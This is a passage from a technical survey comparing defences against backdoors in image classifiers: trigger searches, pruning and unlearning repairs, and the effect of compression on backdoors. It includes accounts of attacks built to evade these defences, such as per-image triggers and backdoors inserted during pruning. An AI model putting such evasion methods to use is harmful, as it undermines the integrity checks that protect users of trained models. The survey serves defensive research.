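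The method doesn't need to reconstruct the trigger perfectly. In the four-pixel attack with one source class, the search on the wide network recovered only the topmost pixel. That pixel alone achieved an ASR of 99.0% on an undefended network, so it was apparently the part of the trigger that the network had learned.

The settings also don't need careful tuning, at least on the wide network. Xiang and colleagues varied the required share of moved images from 82% to 98% and λ from ¼ to 4. At every setting, they detected both attacks they tried, although cleansing got somewhat worse towards the extremes. They did not repeat this test on the compact network, where the higher FPR leaves less room for error.

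### Stronger triggers and more classes

The method assumes that the trigger is small. To see what happens when it isn't, Xiang and colleagues strengthened the chessboard in five steps, using three source classes and the wide network.

| Brightening of every other pixel (scale of 0 to 255) | ASR without a defence | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.5% | 95.8% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 99.6% | 97.2% | 8.4% |
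| 5 | 100% | 89.0% | 7.7% |
| 7 | 99.5% | 82.5% | 12.2% |
| 9 | 100% | 71.3% | 2.4% |

They detected all five attacks easily, but with the strongest trigger, about 172 of the 600 poisoned images remained in the training set. They don't report the attack success rate after retraining on this data, and that many poisoned images could well be enough to keep the backdoor working.

The TPR probably falls because of the stopping rule. A network trained on a chessboard of strength 9 may already respond to one of strength 5. The search would then stop at about 5, and subtracting the pattern it found would leave a chessboard of strength 4 in the poisoned images. People can see the grid at strengths 7 and 9, so a defender might catch these attacks by looking at the images. But a visible trigger can also look innocent, such as a sticker on a road sign.

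Running time is a more serious obstacle for datasets with many classes, because the number of pairs to search grows with the square of the number of classes. On CIFAR-10, searching all 90 pairs with the wide network took an average of 2,775 seconds, or about 31 seconds per pair, compared with 3,060 seconds for ordinary training.

| Dataset | Classes | Pairs to search | Time at 31 seconds per pair |
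|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 90 | 46 minutes |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 9,900 | about 3.5 days |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 999,000 | about a year |

The last two times are extrapolations, and the one for ImageNet ignores its larger images. On CIFAR-100, the method removed 93.5% of the poisoned images and reduced the ASR from 98.0% to 0.15%. A compact network should make each step of the search faster, but Xiang and colleagues don't report times for theirs.

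### Triggers that change from image to image

An attacker can defeat the search more directly by using a different trigger for each image, which leaves no single pattern to find. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, trained a second network to generate these triggers. They also trained the classifier on correctly labelled images carrying triggers made for other images, so that it would learn to ignore them.

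On CIFAR-10, images with their own triggers had an ASR of 99.3%. When an image carried another image's trigger, the classifier still gave the correct answer 88% of the time. No single small pattern changes the predicted label for most images in a class, and Neural Cleanse, an early trigger-search method from 2019 that assumes such a pattern exists, failed to detect the backdoor. The 2020 search relies on the same assumption.

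The attacker in this experiment controlled all of the training, so the result applies most directly to someone who downloads a trained network. A defender who trains the network themselves is safe from that version of the attack, but an attacker could still put image-specific triggers into a dataset.

Even when one trigger works on every image, finding it may not be enough to repair a trained network. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) found that other patterns could still activate a backdoor after a repair had stopped the original trigger from working. Training-set cleansing is less exposed to this problem because the defender discards the backdoored network and trains a new one.

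### Newer searches on other networks

Most later trigger searches are designed for defenders who have only the trained network. Neural Cleanse searches for one pattern per target class instead of one per pair of classes, so its computation grows in proportion to the number of classes. UNICORN (2023) and BTI-DBF (2024) train a small network to imitate how the attacker changes images, so the change can differ between images.

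*REFINE* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2025) tested BTI-DBF on four network designs with CIFAR-10. It used the trigger BTI-DBF found to train a network that cleans each image before classification, then measured the remaining ASR.

| Attack | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch (BadNets) | 5.6% | 4.4% | 2.8% | 6.8% |
| Slight warping of the image | 4.4% | 2.9% | 0.9% | 4.2% |
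| Patch trained to survive physical changes | 9.5% | 9.2% | 9.2% | 8.0% |
| Rotation of the image | 4.8% | 13.1% | 3.6% | 98.7% |
| Faint blended picture | 61.5% | 37.0% | 74.5% | 98.7% |
| Patch with correct labels | 88.9% | 42.1% | 22.0% | 74.2% |
| Patches designed to avoid separation | 46.0% | 33.1% | 25.3% | 45.7% |

For six of the seven attacks, whether the defence worked depended on the attack rather than the network. It brought the ASR below 10% on all four networks for three attacks, and on none of them for three others. Against the seventh attack, rotation, it worked well on two of the convolutional networks and fairly well on the third, but not at all on the transformer. Some of the ASRs on DenseNet-121 are lower partly because the attacks were weaker on that network. The patch with correct labels, for instance, had an ASR of only 57.7% there before any defence.

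This is some evidence that trigger searches depend little on the network's design, but none of the four networks is compact, and the ResNet-18 is the standard wide version. Chen, Shao and colleagues were also promoting a rival defence that doesn't search for a trigger. They argue that searches often find false triggers, which are patterns that exploit the network's ordinary sensitivity to small changes instead of the backdoor. In the blended attack, for example, the pattern that BTI-DBF recovered looked quite different from the real trigger.

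False triggers also cause false alarms. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) measured how often this happens in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*. Miller and Kesidis were also on the 2020 team. For each dataset, the three researchers trained ten clean networks and ten backdoored ones per attack, and ran every detector five times on each network. They poisoned as few images as they could while keeping the attack effective.

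The method closest to the 2020 search was PT-RED, which looks for the smallest pattern that, when added to images of one class, makes the classifier assign them to another. It had 10 to 100 clean images per class instead of a whole training set. The figures below show its results before and after an improvement that Yang and colleagues propose. In both attacks, the trigger made the classifier assign images from every other class to the target class.

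| Network and dataset | False alarms on clean networks | Chessboard attacks detected | Small-patch attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 38%, then 28% | 100%, then 100% | 0%, then 54% |
| MobileNet, road signs | 58%, then 34% | 78%, then 90% | 44%, then 42% |
| ResNet-34, 40 classes of small ImageNet pictures | 0%, then 0% | 88%, then 100% | 40%, then 56% |

The false alarm rates on the first two datasets are far above the one in 24 that Xiang and colleagues reported in 2020. The small number of clean images may be part of the reason. PT-RED did much better against the chessboard, which the attacker adds to the image, than against the patch, which replaces the pixels underneath. Against image-specific triggers on CIFAR-10, it detected the attack in only 4% of runs. PT-RED did worse with MobileNet than with ResNet-18 on the chessboard and on false alarms, but the dataset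 also differed, so this is weak evidence about the effect of size.

BTI-DBF has a different problem because, in its original form, it always outputs a target class. Yang and colleagues therefore got a false alarm from it on every clean network. It is useful for working out what a trigger looks like only once there is other evidence of a backdoor. It takes about 15 minutes on CIFAR-10, according to Chen, Shao and colleagues.

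Yang and colleagues propose an improvement to handle classes that are easy to reach even without a backdoor. If trucks have very distinctive wheels, for example, a small pattern suggesting wheels might make a network with no backdoor classify many images as trucks. Their method first uses a few clean images to learn which activations are typical of each class. During the search, it then penalises candidate patterns that produce those activations, which should leave mainly patterns that work through a backdoor. Their best detector combined this penalty with a search for the input that makes the network favour one class by the widest margin. Its false alarm rate was between 4% and 14% on the three datasets.

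The penalty makes the search depend on one layer's activations again. On ResNet-18, the best detector caught 96% of attacks with a small patch and one source class when it used the last convolutional layer, but 74% when it used the ninth. If a narrow layer mixes the trigger's activations with those typical of the class, the penalty could suppress the trigger along with the class's normal patterns. Yang and colleagues did not test this by varying the width of a network.

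## Can a backdoor be removed from a small network after training?

Model cleansing means repairing a network that is already trained. In the usual experiment, the defender has between 10 and 5,000 clean images but doesn't know the trigger or the target class. Researchers have removed backdoors from small networks under these conditions, but some methods reduce a small network's clean accuracy far more than a large one's. Deleting whole filters causes the worst losses.

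### Deleting idle filters

Fine-pruning, an early method from 2018, assumes that the backdoor is in filters that respond to the trigger but are inactive on clean images. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) describes how fine-pruning works.

1. Pass the clean images through the network and record the average activation of each filter in the last convolutional layer.
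2. Delete filters one at a time, starting with the least active, until accuracy on some held-out clean images drops below a set limit.
3. Train the network a little further on the clean images to recover lost accuracy.

Fine-pruning worked well against a simple trigger on the standard ResNet-18. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) used it with 500 clean images to cut the attack success rate (ASR) of BadNets from almost 100% to 5.3%, while clean accuracy fell by only 1.6 points. When the trigger was a picture blended faintly into the whole image, the ASR after fine-pruning was still 65%.

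The results were much worse on the small network in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2021). This network is a cut-down VGG with six convolutional layers of 32, 32, 64, 64, 128 and 128 filters. That works out to about 0.3 million weights, compared with 11 million in the standard ResNet-18 and about the same number as in the narrowed version that Xiang and colleagues trained. Even with 5,000 clean images, fine-pruning left an attack success rate (ASR) of about 90% or more in six of seven attacks on CIFAR-10, including 96.7% for BadNets.

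A small network may have few idle filters, which would force the backdoor to share filters with ordinary features. Pruning would then reach the accuracy limit before it removed the filters that carry the backdoor. The two teams trained and attacked their networks separately, so size is not the only possible explanation. For instance, Zeng and colleagues poisoned 20% of the training images, which is a high rate. But when they poisoned only 0.5% with one of the triggers, the ASR after fine-pruning was still 94%.

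### Deleting sensitive filters

Wu and Wang's own method, adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), is designed to find filters, which they call neurons, that are easy to switch on by mistake. Suppose a filter responds to the chessboard in the car-and-truck example. On an ordinary car, its weighted sum of inputs might be 1.0 and its bias, a constant added to that sum, −1.2, for a total of −0.2. The network replaces this negative total with 0, so the filter is idle. Multiplying the weights by 1.4 and the bias by 0.6 changes the total to 1.4 − 0.72 = 0.68. The filter is now active, and the network may classify the car as a truck even though there is no chessboard on it.

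Wu and Wang found that backdoored networks make more mistakes than clean ones when they disturb all the filters in this way, and that most of the mistakes are in favour of the target class. ANP therefore searches for a mask, with one number m between 0 and 1 for each filter, that solves

minimise over m: α L(m ⊙ w, b) + (1 − α) max over δ, ξ of L((m + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b)

Here w and b are the network's weights and biases, and L is the loss, which measures the network's error on the clean images. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying all of a filter's weights by that filter's number. The first term keeps the masked network accurate. The second is the loss under the most harmful disturbance, with each δ and ξ between −ε and ε. Wu and Wang set ε, the perturbation budget, to 0.4 and α to 0.2. At the end, they delete every filter whose mask value is below 0.2 and leave the rest unchanged.

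On ResNet-18 with 500 clean images, Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) reduced the attack success rate to below 1% for five of six attacks and to 4% for the other. Clean accuracy fell by an average of 1.5 points. ANP chooses which filters to prune by their sensitivity, whereas pruning to save computation removes the filters that contribute least.

### Finding a harmful pattern and training it away

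I-BAU, which Zeng and colleagues introduced, disturbs the images instead of the filters. Its objective is

minimise over θ: max over δ of (1/n) Σ L(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ C

where θ stands for all the network's weights, f_θ(x) is its output for image x, and the xᵢ are n clean images with correct labels yᵢ. The inner step looks for one pattern δ, no larger than C, that does the most damage when added to every image. The outer step changes the weights so that the network classifies the images correctly despite the pattern. Because any wrong answer counts as damage, I-BAU doesn't need to search each class separately.

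Alternating between finding the most harmful pattern and updating the weights gave erratic results. This approach ignores how the most harmful pattern changes when the weights change. I-BAU estimates that effect and includes it in each weight update. On CIFAR-10, it usually removed a backdoor with one target class in a single round, which took about seven seconds.

Adversarial weight masking (AWM) combines parts of both methods. Chai and Chen (2022), in *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking*, give every individual weight its own mask value between 0 and 1 and solve

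minimise over m: α L(x; m ⊙ θ) + β max over Δ of L(x + Δ; m ⊙ θ) + γ‖m‖₁

As in I-BAU, Δ is one pattern added to all the images, but its absolute pixel changes can sum to at most τ. The last term, a small number γ times the sum of all the mask values, pushes the mask towards zero. AWM deletes a weight only if its mask value reaches zero, so it can weaken the part of a filter that responds to the trigger and keep the rest.

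| Method | What it disturbs | What it changes | Number of adjustable items, ResNet-18 | Number of adjustable items, small VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | Nothing | Deletes filters in the last convolutional layer, then retrains | 512 filters | 128 filters |
| ANP | Filters | Deletes filters in any layer | about 4,800 filters | 448 filters |
| I-BAU | Images | Changes any weight | about 11 million weights | about 0.3 million weights |
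| AWM | Images | Scales down any weight | about 11 million weights | about 0.3 million weights |

### How much one filter matters

To remove the blended-picture backdoor from ResNet-18, ANP deleted 233 of its 4,810 neurons (counting the ten outputs), or about 5%. Deleting 233 filters from the small VGG would remove more than half the network. A backdoor in a smaller network probably occupies fewer filters, but even 5% of the small VGG would be 22 filters, and each supplies a larger share of the next layer's input than a filter in ResNet-18 does. One filter is 1/32 of the first layer in the small VGG and 1/64 in ResNet-18. In the last convolutional layer, the shares are 1/128 and 1/512.

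Chai and Chen note that in networks with batch normalisation, a step that rescales each channel after a convolution, ANP applies its mask to this step, so deleting a filter cuts off a whole channel's information. They argue that a small network with few layers will inevitably lose something useful for clean images. Unlike the small VGG, ResNet-18 also has shortcuts that carry information past a deleted filter, so width is only part of the difference.

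A backdoor can sometimes be removed from a small network with little loss of accuracy. Wu and Wang also tested ANP on a network with two convolutional layers and two others, trained on handwritten digits, and the result depended on which layer they pruned. Deleting two filters in the second layer reduced the ASR to 0.4% and left clean accuracy at 99.0%. When they pruned the fully connected layer instead, deleting 150 neurons still left an ASR of 4.4% and lowered accuracy to 92.5%.

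### The same repairs on ResNet-18 and a small VGG

Chai and Chen compared ANP, I-BAU and AWM on the standard ResNet-18 and the small VGG that Zeng and colleagues had used. They poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10's training images with each of five triggers and varied the number of clean images available for the repair. Their ASR includes test images that already belong to the target class, so a network with no backdoor scores about 10%. They count an ASR below 15% as a successful removal.

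Against the BadNets trigger, ANP with 500 clean images reduced clean accuracy from 87.8% to 83.4% on ResNet-18 and from 86.0% to 73.2% on the small VGG. With 50 images, clean accuracy fell to 81.1% on ResNet-18 and 49.8% on the small VGG. Results were similar for the other triggers. The following figures are the loss of clean accuracy in percentage points, averaged over the five triggers.

| Clean images | ANP, ResNet-18 | ANP, small VGG | I-BAU, ResNet-18 | I-BAU, small VGG | AWM, ResNet-18 | AWM, small VGG |
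|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2.2 | 18.0 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| 500 | 4.7 | 19.2 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 3.0 | 6.8 |
| 50 | 15.5 | 38.2 | 24.9 | 15.2 | 9.2 | 12.8 |

ANP lowered the small VGG's accuracy by 18 points even with 5,000 clean images, so a shortage of images can't be the main reason for the drop. The network's clean accuracy before the repair was only two points below ResNet-18's, so it was not particularly weak beforehand.

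The backdoor itself was no harder for ANP to remove from the small VGG. With 500 images, ANP left an ASR above 30% for two of the five triggers on each network. Chai and Chen also varied the threshold for deleting a filter, but at any setting they found it hard to get both a low ASR and high clean accuracy on the small VGG. They don't say whether they tried a smaller perturbation budget, which Wu and Wang needed for MobileNetV2.

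Part of AWM's design tests the argument about whole channels more directly. Chai and Chen changed only ANP's mask, giving each weight its own mask value instead of using one value per filter. On the small VGG, they tested this change against one trigger, an invisible one with a limit on the total change to the image.

| Clean images | ANP's loss of accuracy, small VGG | Regained by masking weights, small VGG | Regained by masking weights, ResNet-18 |
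|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 11.4 points | 1.6 points | 0.3 points |
| 100 | 19.8 points | 9.3 points | −1.3 points |
| 10 | 39.1 points | 23.7 points | −6.7 points |

Masking individual weights helped the small VGG however many images were used, but on ResNet-18 it made little difference or did harm. This supports the view that deleting whole channels is especially harmful in a small network. But with 500 images, masking weights recovered only a small part of the loss. Disturbing the images instead of the network recovered another 5.7 points, so how ANP searches for the backdoor was also a problem.

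The accuracy lost to pruning also depends on the task. On a dataset of road signs with 43 classes, ANP never lowered the small VGG's accuracy by more than 4 points, even with one clean image per class. Before the repair, the network's accuracy was about 98% on the signs, compared with about 86% on CIFAR-10. The loss was likely small because road signs are easier to tell apart and leave a small network with spare filters. If so, the loss depends on the network's size relative to its task, as in the theory of spare capacity.

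### Where the small network was easier to repair

I-BAU often showed the opposite pattern when clean images were scarce. With 200 clean images, the BadNets attack's ASR after the repair was 83.9% on ResNet-18 and 14.8% on the small VGG. The table gives the ASR after each of the three repairs, all with 200 clean images.

| Trigger | ANP, ResNet-18 | ANP, small VGG | I-BAU, ResNet-18 | I-BAU, small VGG | AWM, ResNet-18 | AWM, small VGG |
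|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square (BadNets) | 11.5% | 13.4% | 83.9% | 14.8% | 10.9% | 12.8% |
| Square optimised to excite the network | 10.5% | 36.3% | 99.9% | 10.7% | 9.4% | 14.4% |
| Watermark optimised to excite the network | 66.3% | 8.5% | 20.7% | 10.4% | 11.1% | 17.9% |
| Invisible, few pixels changed | 18.2% | 73.1% | 28.9% | 95.5% | 17.8% | 33.7% |
| Invisible, small total change | 30.7% | 0.9% | 50.5% | 6.4% | 11.5% | 6.4% |

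The exception was the invisible trigger that changes few pixels. Against this trigger, I-BAU left an attack success rate of 95.5% on the small VGG and 28.9% on ResNet-18. The other two methods also did worse on the small VGG with this trigger.

I-BAU may need more data on a large network because it can change any of about 11 million weights. Many possible changes would improve the network's answers on a few hundred images without removing the backdoor. With 5,000 images, I-BAU succeeded against all five triggers on both networks, which fits this explanation.

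Some of the difference could also come from settings that suit one network better than another, rather than from network size. Zeng and colleagues developed I-BAU on this same small VGG, and Wu and Wang developed ANP mainly on ResNet-18. In Chai and Chen's comparison, each method tended to do better on the network its designers had used.

On the road signs, I-BAU with 100 clean images left a lower ASR on the small VGG than on ResNet-18 in four of six attacks and a higher one in the other two. For BadNets, the CIFAR-10 result was reversed, with an ASR of 59.7% on the small VGG and 3.5% on ResNet-18. A defender therefore can't assume that I-BAU will repair a small network more easily, even if the trigger is the same.

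### One clean image per class

Chai and Chen designed AWM for defenders who have very little clean data. In their hardest test on CIFAR-10, the defender had ten images, one from each class. On ResNet-18, AWM reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of all five triggers to between 9% and 11%, leaving clean accuracy between 70% and 78%. ANP left an ASR of 14% to 76%, and I-BAU left an ASR of at least 89%.

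They then tested ANP and AWM on MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNet V2, another lightweight design, using a different set of four attacks. One blended noise into the whole image, one added patches to correctly labelled images, and one slightly warped the image. The fourth used the same warping but sent each class to a different target class. Each entry below gives clean accuracy and then the ASR, in per cent.

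| Network and attack | No repair | ANP | AWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShuffleNet V2, blended noise | 84.4 / 99.9 | 44.2 / 32.5 | 69.8 / 2.7 |
| ShuffleNet V2, correct labels | 83.4 / 99.8 | 62.5 / 6.5 | 70.3 / 2.2 |
| ShuffleNet V2, warping | 89.9 / 99.2 | 64.4 / 4.8 | 76.4 / 7.5 |
| ShuffleNet V2, warping, many targets | 89.6 / 84.3 | 72.6 / 10.0 | 75.8 / 9.7 |
| MobileNetV2, blended noise | 88.8 / 99.8 | 52.0 / 85.3 | 67.9 / 2.1 |
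| MobileNetV2, correct labels | 87.7 / 100 | 57.7 / 22.1 | 66.7 / 9.7 |
| MobileNetV2, warping | 93.8 / 91.0 | 75.3 / 19.0 | 74.3 / 8.9 |
| MobileNetV2, warping, many targets | 94.1 / 92.7 | 79.3 / 10.3 | 81.0 / 13.4 |

AWM brought the attack success rate below 15% in all eight cases, but it lowered clean accuracy by 13 to 21 points. ANP failed in four of the eight and lowered clean accuracy by 15 to 40 points. Few owners would accept either repair if they could get more clean images, and an owner with a good alternative network would do better to discard the backdoored one.

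A low ASR also doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone, because patterns other than the original trigger may still activate it. AWM and I-BAU search for any harmful pattern, which should help, but they act only on the patterns they find.

Chai and Chen noticed that the gap between ANP and AWM was somewhat smaller on ShuffleNet and MobileNet than on the small VGG. They write that these two networks have more layers but fewer parameters, and suggest that the success of neuron pruning may therefore depend more on depth than on the number of weights. The comparison is weak evidence for this because the standard MobileNetV2 has about seven times as many weights as the small VGG, so it is both deeper and larger. Chai and Chen also used different attacks on it.

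The number of filters isn't enough to tell whether a backdoor can be removed either. MobileNetV2 has about 17,000 by calculation, more than three times as many as ResNet-18, but some of its layers have only 16 or 24. Deleting one filter from such a layer removes a large share of what reaches the rest of the network. Pruning these narrow layers could therefore do a lot of damage, even though the network has thousands of filters elsewhere.

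With more clean data, ANP can work on MobileNetV2. Wu and Wang removed a BadNets backdoor from it, but first had to lower the perturbation budget from 0.4 to 0.2 because the search did not converge at 0.4. MobileNetV2's clean accuracy dropped sharply once they deleted more than 5% of its neurons, while ResNet-18 had a low ASR only after they had deleted about 5%. Pruning the same share of every network would therefore sharply reduce the accuracy of some and leave the backdoor in others. Deleting all filters whose mask value was below a fixed threshold worked better, and thresholds from 0.2 to 0.5 gave a low ASR and high accuracy on all four networks they tried.

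### A theorem that includes width

Zeng and colleagues also studied how well a repair carries over from the clean images that the defender used to new ones. A network might learn to ignore a harmful pattern on 5,000 known images and still respond to it on others. Their theorem gives an upper limit that holds with high probability:

error on new images ≤ error on the repair images + [48 ln n · (‖X‖ + √n) · √ln(2W(W + n)) / (γn)] · R + smaller terms

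Both errors are for images with the harmful pattern added. Here n is the number of clean images, ‖X‖ measures the size of the image data, and R depends on the size of the weights in each layer. The error on the repair images also counts answers that are right by less than a margin γ, which is unrelated to the γ in AWM. W is the largest dimension of any layer, which Zeng and colleagues treat as the network's width.

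A larger W increases the right-hand side, so the guarantee gets weaker as the network gets wider. The effect is small because W is inside a logarithm and a square root. With 5,000 clean images, doubling W from 512 to 1,024 raises the factor containing W by about 2.5%. A wider first layer also weakens the guarantee through R.

To test the theorem, Zeng and colleagues trained three networks on CIFAR-10 with the optimised watermark as the trigger, repaired them with I-BAU, and measured the gap between their error on the repair images and their error on test images. They averaged the figures over five runs.

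| Network | Weights | Maximum width | Error gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.7 million | 512 | 0.35 |
| GoogLeNet | 6.6 million | 832 | 0.27 |
| DenseNet-121 | 8.0 million | 1,024 | 0.24 |

The gap shrinks as the maximum width, W, grows. Zeng and colleagues conclude that wider networks generalise the repair better, and that this agrees with their theorem. But the theorem's upper limit on the gap rises with W. The actual gap can fall while that limit rises, so the measurements neither contradict the theorem nor support it.

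The theorem's definition of W also includes the input, and a CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Read literally, this definition makes W at least 3,072 for all three networks, so the experiment may not have varied W in the way the table suggests.

Comparing the three networks also doesn't isolate the effect of width, because they differ in depth, in how their layers connect and in total weights. The one with the smallest maximum width has the most weights. Any of these differences could explain a gap of 0.11 points, which amounts to five or six images if the test set had 5,000, as in the main experiments. To measure the effect of width, Zeng and colleagues would have had to repair several versions of one network that differed only in the number of filters per layer.

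The number of clean images had a much clearer effect. On ResNet-18, the gap was 1.67 points with 500 images, 0.71 with 2,500 and 0.35 with 5,000. This does agree with the theorem, in which the limit falls as n grows. Collecting more clean data looks far more useful than choosing a wider network for a defender who wants a repair to carry over to new images.

### Sixteen repairs on four networks

Dunnett and colleagues ran the broadest test in 2024, with 122,236 experiments. They tested sixteen repair methods against eight kinds of backdoor, using 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class. The networks were VGG-19, EfficientNet-B3, MobileNetV3-Large (a successor to MobileNetV2) and a slightly modified ResNet-18. VGG-19 is much larger than the small VGG in the earlier experiments.

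Most methods gave inconsistent results across the four networks. ANP's median ASR was noticeably higher on MobileNet, as one would expect if pruning works less well on lightweight networks. However, Dunnett and colleagues list a perturbation budget of 0.4 for ANP on every dataset and no separate value for MobileNet. Wu and Wang had found this budget too large for the previous version of MobileNet. The weaker result may therefore be at least partly due to this setting, and a defender who adjusted it might do better.

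I-BAU has no result on MobileNet because the available program didn't work with that network. AWM did worse than ANP overall, the reverse of what Chai and Chen had found. Dunnett and colleagues criticise the term in AWM that pushes the mask towards zero, because it doesn't account for network size. With γ set to 10⁻⁷, as in their tests, this term starts at about 1.1 on ResNet-18 and 0.03 on the small VGG, so the same γ could affect the two networks quite differently. But Chai and Chen found that values between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁵ worked about equally well in a test with one attack, so this may not be why AWM did worse.

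Shared adversarial unlearning (SAU), a method from 2023, was the most consistent across the four networks. It keeps one copy of the backdoored network unchanged and repairs another.

1. For each clean image, search for a small change that makes both networks give the same wrong answer.
2. Train the network under repair to stop giving that answer, while keeping it accurate on the unchanged image.
3. Repeat the search with the updated network.

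Because the unchanged copy still has the backdoor, a change that causes the same error in both networks is more likely to resemble the trigger than one that causes an error only in the network being repaired. Unlike ANP, SAU doesn't have to remove filters, which may be why its results depended less on the type of network. It reduced clean accuracy more than further training on clean images alone did. It also often failed to restore the right answer. For example, the network might stop classifying a car with the trigger as a truck but still not classify it as a car.

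None of the newer pruning methods had a better median result than fine-pruning, which was already six years old. Only SAU and FT-SAM did clearly better than further training on clean images. FT-SAM also trains the network further, but in a way that keeps it accurate when its weights change slightly.

*CL-Guard* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), like some earlier methods, selects neurons. It uses clean images to estimate how much each neuron contributes to the network's answers, keeps 60% of the neurons as critical, masks the others and trains the network further. A second copy of the network then helps to restore useful neurons without reviving the backdoor. Averaged over several networks, datasets and attacks, CL-Guard scored about 21% higher than FT-SAM on the team's own index of effectiveness.

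The 60% share could be a weakness on small networks. Xiao and colleagues chose it because only about 30% of neurons usually rank as important, which leaves room to add some of the less important ones. A small network near the limit of its capacity may need more than 60% of its neurons for its ordinary task. The later training might make up for the loss, but an average over several networks can't show whether it does on the smallest ones.

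## Does compressing a network remove a backdoor?

Compressing a network does not reliably remove a backdoor. An ordinary backdoor can survive even when compression ruins the network's clean accuracy, and an attacker who controls training can build one that starts working only after compression. Some recent defences remove backdoors from networks that will be compressed, but they rely on a separate cleaning step.

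### Small from the start or made small later

The compact ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 have few weights from the start of training. Developers also make small networks by training a large one and then compressing it, usually in one of three ways.

- Pruning sets individual weights to zero or deletes whole channels.
- Quantization stores each weight at lower precision, typically 8 or 4 bits instead of 32. With 8 bits a weight can take 256 values, and with 4 bits only 16. If the permitted values are 0.01 apart, a weight of 0.0237 becomes 0.02.
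- Low-rank compression replaces a layer's table of weights with a product of smaller tables, which keeps the strongest patterns in the weights and drops the weakest.

Unlike a network that is small from the start, which has to learn the trigger with few weights, a compressed network may have learned it with many. Compression then changes those weights, and the backdoor may or may not survive.

A compressed network can also differ in shape from a compact one. Storing the wide ResNet-18 at 8 bits shrinks it from about 45 megabytes to 11, but its last activation vector still has 512 numbers, so cluster impurity would probably still fail on it. Deleting channels could give the wide network exactly the same shape as the compact ResNet-18, but its weights would still come from a larger network.

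*RIBAC* (Phan, Shi and colleagues, 2022) directly compared networks trained with most of their weights fixed at zero from the start with networks pruned to the same number of weights after training. Both used a version of ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. The attack slightly warped each image and made the network assign it to the class after its true one. Each entry gives clean accuracy and then the attack success rate (ASR), in per cent.

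| Share of weights kept | Sparse from the start | Pruned after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 94.0 / 93.6 | 93.2 / 92.9 |
| 1/8 | 93.3 / 93.0 | 88.3 / 88.2 |
| 1/16 | 92.5 / 92.2 | 69.0 / 69.5 |
| 1/32 | 89.3 / 88.6 | 39.1 / 38.9 |

With 1/32 of the weights, the backdoor still worked well in the network that was sparse from the start but not in the pruned one. Clean accuracy in the pruned network fell as far as the attack's success rate, so pruning didn't affect the backdoor selectively. The attack's success also depends on clean accuracy, since the network has to recognise a car before it can choose the class after "car". Phan, Shi and colleagues don't mention any further training after pruning, which would normally recover some of the lost accuracy and might strengthen the backdoor too.

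In their main result, the attacker compresses the network and inserts the backdoor during pruning. The full network is clean, so testing it could not reveal the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, road signs and a reduced version of ImageNet, the attack success rate was between 98% and 100%, even with only 1/32 of the weights left. Clean accuracy was close to that of ordinary pruning, so the owner would have little reason to suspect an attack.

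### An ordinary backdoor at lower precision

Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, trained the standard ResNet-18 with a backdoor triggered by a white square, then reduced the network's numerical precision. They ran Neural Cleanse, an early method that searches for triggers, on each version.

| Dataset | Precision | Clean accuracy | ASR | Backdoor detected by Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
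| CIFAR-10 | 32 bits | 90.8% | 99.8% | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 bits | 90.8% | 99.8% | No |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 bits | 52.7% | 91.0% | No |
| Road signs | 32 bits | 96.0% | 99.4% | Yes |
| Road signs | 8 bits | 96.0% | 99.4% | No |
| Road signs | 4 bits | 95.6% | 99.3% | Yes |

On CIFAR-10, 4-bit storage lowered the network's clean accuracy by 38 points but its attack success rate by only 9. Compression can therefore make a network nearly useless before it removes the backdoor.

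The 8-bit result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the PyTorch function that Pandey and Ye used leaves convolutional layers at full precision by default. In ResNet-18, it would convert only the final classification layer to 8 bits, and that layer holds about 5,000 of the 11 million weights. This may be why neither accuracy nor the ASR changed.

Neural Cleanse probably failed at 8 bits more because of a problem with its search than because of any change in the backdoor. At full precision on CIFAR-10, the trigger it found for the target class had a size of 215.6, compared with a median of 282.1 across classes. At 8 bits, the size was exactly 27.9 for every class. Pandey and Ye suggest that rounding left the search without useful gradients, the slopes it uses to adjust the pattern. In their 4-bit test, which rounded the weights but did the calculations in 32-bit arithmetic, the search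 still worked on road signs. A defender could test 8-bit weights in the same way.

The study covers one attack and one network design. Four other detectors, including spectral signatures and activation clustering, missed the backdoor even at full precision, so their failures after compression can't be attributed to compression.

### Clean & Compact

A defence can also combine cleaning and compression. In *Clean & Compact*, Phan, Xiao and colleagues (2024) note that triggered images produce unusually strong activations in a backdoored network. They trace these activations to a few dominant patterns in the weights, which their method weakens without using any real images.

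1. Split each convolutional layer's weights into components with a Tucker-2 decomposition, which separates patterns across the input channels from patterns across the output channels. Each component has a singular value σ that measures its strength.
2. Normalise the singular values as (σ − mean) / standard deviation, so that the same threshold can apply to every layer.
3. Scale down the components whose normalised value is above the threshold, which is 4 in the main tests. This is the step meant to remove the backdoor.
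4. Rank the original singular values from all layers together. Keep the components with the largest values until the network reaches the chosen size, and delete the rest.
5. Generate 5,120 artificial images whose activation statistics match those stored in the network. Use them to adjust the batch normalisation layers so that the compressed network imitates the original on these images. Also alter the images to provoke mistakes, and train the compressed network to differ from the original on the altered versions, most of which the original assigns to the target class.

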